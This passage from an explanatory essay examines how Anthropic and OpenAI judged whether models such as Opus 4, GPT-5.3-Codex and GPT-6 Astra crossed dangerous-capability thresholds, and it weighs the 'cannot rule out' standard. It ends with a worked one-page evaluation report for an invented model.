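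The upper threshold is harder to defend. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) notes that five times the 25% baseline is 125%, and that Anthropic doesn't give the maximum score. If the maximum was 100%, no model could have reached the threshold in this trial. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a raw uplift of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was also out of reach, because a group could gain at most 0.75. The trial could then have reassured Anthropic or left it uncertain, but could not have shown a significant added risk.

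The decision also depended on judgement. Sonnet 4 scored above the rule-out threshold on both virology tasks, but Anthropic still ruled out the need for ASL-3 because the model's results were weaker overall and outside experts found it clearly less capable than Opus 4. Some of these experts thought Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

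Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 didn't need the next level, ASL-4, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. It cited the model's results on harder biology tasks, which were similar to the previous model's, and the opinion of one specialist who questioned the model for two days. That is limited evidence for ruling out the need for ASL-4, though the company believed the model was far below this threshold.

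### Small gains and necessary tests

Two months later, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs for its users, "High" for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before the company releases a High model, and also during development if the model is "Critical".

OpenAI classifies a model as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) admits that the company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this. The card argues instead that earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, and that a series of gains can take a model past a threshold even if each one looks minor. This is a good reason not to compare a model only with its predecessor. If each of ten successive releases makes a novice 10% more likely to succeed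 than the release before it, the tenth makes success about 2.6 times as likely as it was before the first.

The evidence that ChatGPT agent had improved was uneven. SecureBio gave it ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. It did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, and it scored below the median expert on correcting laboratory protocols. Seven specialists gave it about 7.7 out of 10 for success on the tasks they tried, but found errors that could set back even somewhat experienced people by months. The results are stronger evidence of improved search and synthesis of information than of a novice's ability to succeed with the agent's help.

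For GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, OpenAI used a more explicit argument. OpenAI defines a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI concluded from severely harmful past attacks that attackers need three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It set a passing mark on a test for each skill.

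OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls passing all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all, and OpenAI concluded only that it could no longer rule out High capability. Because the model had passed every prerequisite, OpenAI had no failed test that could justify treating it as safe.

The previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. On the test OpenAI associates with that skill, the newer model scored 90% and the older one 87%. The test has 34 exercises, each run three times, so the difference is about three runs and could easily be chance. A fixed passing mark may therefore have put two nearly equal models in different classes.

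OpenAI's public statements were less consistent than its argument. Fortune (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits" High, while the company said in its announcement that it lacked definitive evidence and was taking a precaution.

### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra changed as evidence accumulated. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that preliminary evaluation results were strong enough that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

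OpenAI slowed Astra's release while it was still unclear whether the model met the threshold. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company now believed it did, given the right tools and access. This is a stronger claim than the one in August, which was only that OpenAI could not rule this out. AISI later found that Astra beat its hardened range in every completed run, which supports the stronger claim, although a range is still a simulation.

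Anthropic has put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds since it changed its policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had probably crossed CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. The summary cites the model's ability to give specific, actionable information useful even to experts. Anthropic still concluded that catastrophic risks were low. This required judgement because many of the tests had become too easy for the model. These conclusions are compatible because the expected harm from a capable model also depends on who can use it and how well its safeguards work.

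### The case against acting on "cannot rule out"

Precautions have drawbacks even when a model turns out to be harmless. Anthropic says that its ASL-3 filters inevitably block some legitimate requests and use a moderate amount of extra computing power. Astra's safeguards may mistakenly stop long-running tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Withholding a model also prevents defenders from using it to repair software.

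A more fundamental objection to the "cannot rule out" standard is that almost any strong model meets it. No number of failed tests can prove that a model lacks a capability, so a developer that applied the standard literally would have to restrict every model. OpenAI used nearly the same precautionary wording for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT agent, and it also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in biology.

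Ho and Berg agree that the 2025 tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Many developers published too little about their tests for outsiders to judge them, and the tests mostly left out manual skill and laboratory access. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later found no significant uplift from models of that generation.

Ho and Berg still consider Anthropic's decision largely justified, because the same gaps in the evidence left the danger plausible. The later trial doesn't change that conclusion, since it could not rule out a doubling of novices' success.

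In practice, the standard also distinguishes between models. OpenAI considered GPT-5.2-Codex very capable in cybersecurity but did not rate it High, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without ASL-3. Both companies evidently use "cannot rule out" to mean that they no longer have specific reassuring evidence, not that they lack logical proof of safety.

Waiting for proof has its own cost, because a developer that acts only on a positive result will tend to act late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, describe this with a mathematical model. Suppose danger can be measured on a single scale, a system's true level is y, and the threshold is y*. If tests cover the scale above the threshold evenly, with sensitivity k, the chance that they reveal the crossing is

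P(detected) = 1 − e^(−k(y − y*))

When the system has only just reached the threshold (y = y*), the chance of detection is zero. With k = 1, the system has to be 0.7 units past the threshold for an even chance of detection, and 3 units past it for a 95% chance. Doubling the sensitivity halves these distances. The model assumes that tests never give false alarms, so it accounts for the harm of waiting but not of acting too early.

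The reply is strongest for precautions that place little burden on users and that a developer can reverse. The ASL-3 filters covered a narrow range of requests, and Anthropic said it might remove them if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes sending suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to a less capable model, which OpenAI expects to affect a very small share of use. Withholding a model from everyone is a far greater burden and needs better evidence.

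"Cannot rule out" is too vague to justify a decision by itself, because it could describe a probability of 2% or 60%. The break-even probability, above which a precaution is worth taking, might be 1% for a filter and 80% for withholding the model. A developer should give a range for the probability and compare it with the break-even point of each precaution. If the whole range is above or below a precaution's break-even point, the decision about that precaution is clear even though the probability is uncertain.

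### Declaring the assumptions

A probability is only as good as the assumptions behind it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators make developers publish these assumptions, justify them and submit them to outside experts. For a claim that an existing model lacks a dangerous capability, they list three:

- **Threats:** the evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
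- **Proxies:** a model that fails the proxy task can't do the target task by some other route.
- **Elicitation:** the evaluators have brought out the model's abilities well enough.

All three must hold for a failed test to be reassuring. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, there is only a 73% chance that they all are.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse if evaluators understand the threats as well as attackers do. But they see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own.

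Claims about future models require seven assumptions. One is that warning signs will appear before the dangerous capability does and leave enough time to stop. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can currently justify this assumption, because no method predicts whether there will be a gap between the warning signs and the capability, or how large it will be.

They want regulators to halt development if a system is too likely to be dangerous or if the justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. They think several of these assumptions are currently impossible to justify, so a strict version of the rule would stop much of the work at the leading companies. A regulator unwilling to stop that much work could still require the declaration and use it to choose safeguards.

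The proposal mainly concerns claims of safety, but evaluators should also declare the assumptions behind an alarming result. A claim that a model is dangerous may depend on the assumption that the model didn't remember the answers, or that the test was no easier than the real task. If publishing an assumption would show attackers a new method, evaluators can leave that assumption out of the public version and give it to the reviewers.

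### A one-page report

The form below applies this to an invented model, Larch 2. Evaluators would fill in the target task, passing marks, likelihood ratios and break-even probabilities before running the tests.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and conditions | Larch 2 without refusal training, with a debugger, feedback on each attempt and up to 50 million tokens per attempt |
| Target task | Taking over a fully protected browser on a stranger's computer |
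| Actor | A criminal group with ordinary programming skills, $50,000 and one month |
| Assumption about threats | Two outside specialists agree that this is a likely route for such a group. The report doesn't cover tricking people into installing harmful software |
| Proxy 1 | Exploit a browser without its sandbox. Passing mark: one working exploit. Result: 3 successes in 40 attempts |
| Proxy 2 | Escape the sandbox after taking over one part of the browser. Passing mark: one escape. Result: no successes in 40 attempts |
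| Assumptions about proxies | The target task requires both skills. The flaws became public after the model's training data ended |
| Assumption about elicitation | A second team found no easy way to improve the results. There is still a 30% chance that a capable model would fail proxy 2, mainly because of undetected faults |
| Starting probability | 10%, with a range of 5% to 20%, from specialists who hadn't seen the results |
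| Likelihood ratios | 16 for passing proxy 1 (80% of capable models and 5% of others). 0.32 for then failing proxy 2 (30% and 95%) |
| Probability of the capability | 36%, with a range of 21% to 56% |
| Propensity | Not measured. The report covers misuse only |
| Filter on exploit requests | Costs $15 million a year and prevents $150 million of harm if the model is capable. Break-even: 10%. Decision: adopt |
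| Withholding the model | Costs a further $400 million and prevents a further $500 million of harm. Break-even: 80%. Decision: do not adopt |
| What would change the decision | One sandbox escape would raise the probability to 96%, so the developer would withhold the model. Repeat the tests in six months or when better tools appear |
| Outside review | The reviewers' names, what they could see and where they disagreed |

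The whole range is above the break-even point for the filter and below the one for withholding the model, so the specialists' disagreement about the starting probability doesn't affect either decision. But the range depends on the likelihood ratios being correct. If solutions to the flaws had been in the training data, and the ratio for proxy 1 were only 3.2, as in the earlier example of a contaminated test, the central estimate would drop from 36% to about 10%, right at the filter's break-even point. Reviewers should therefore start by checking when the flaws and their solutions became public.
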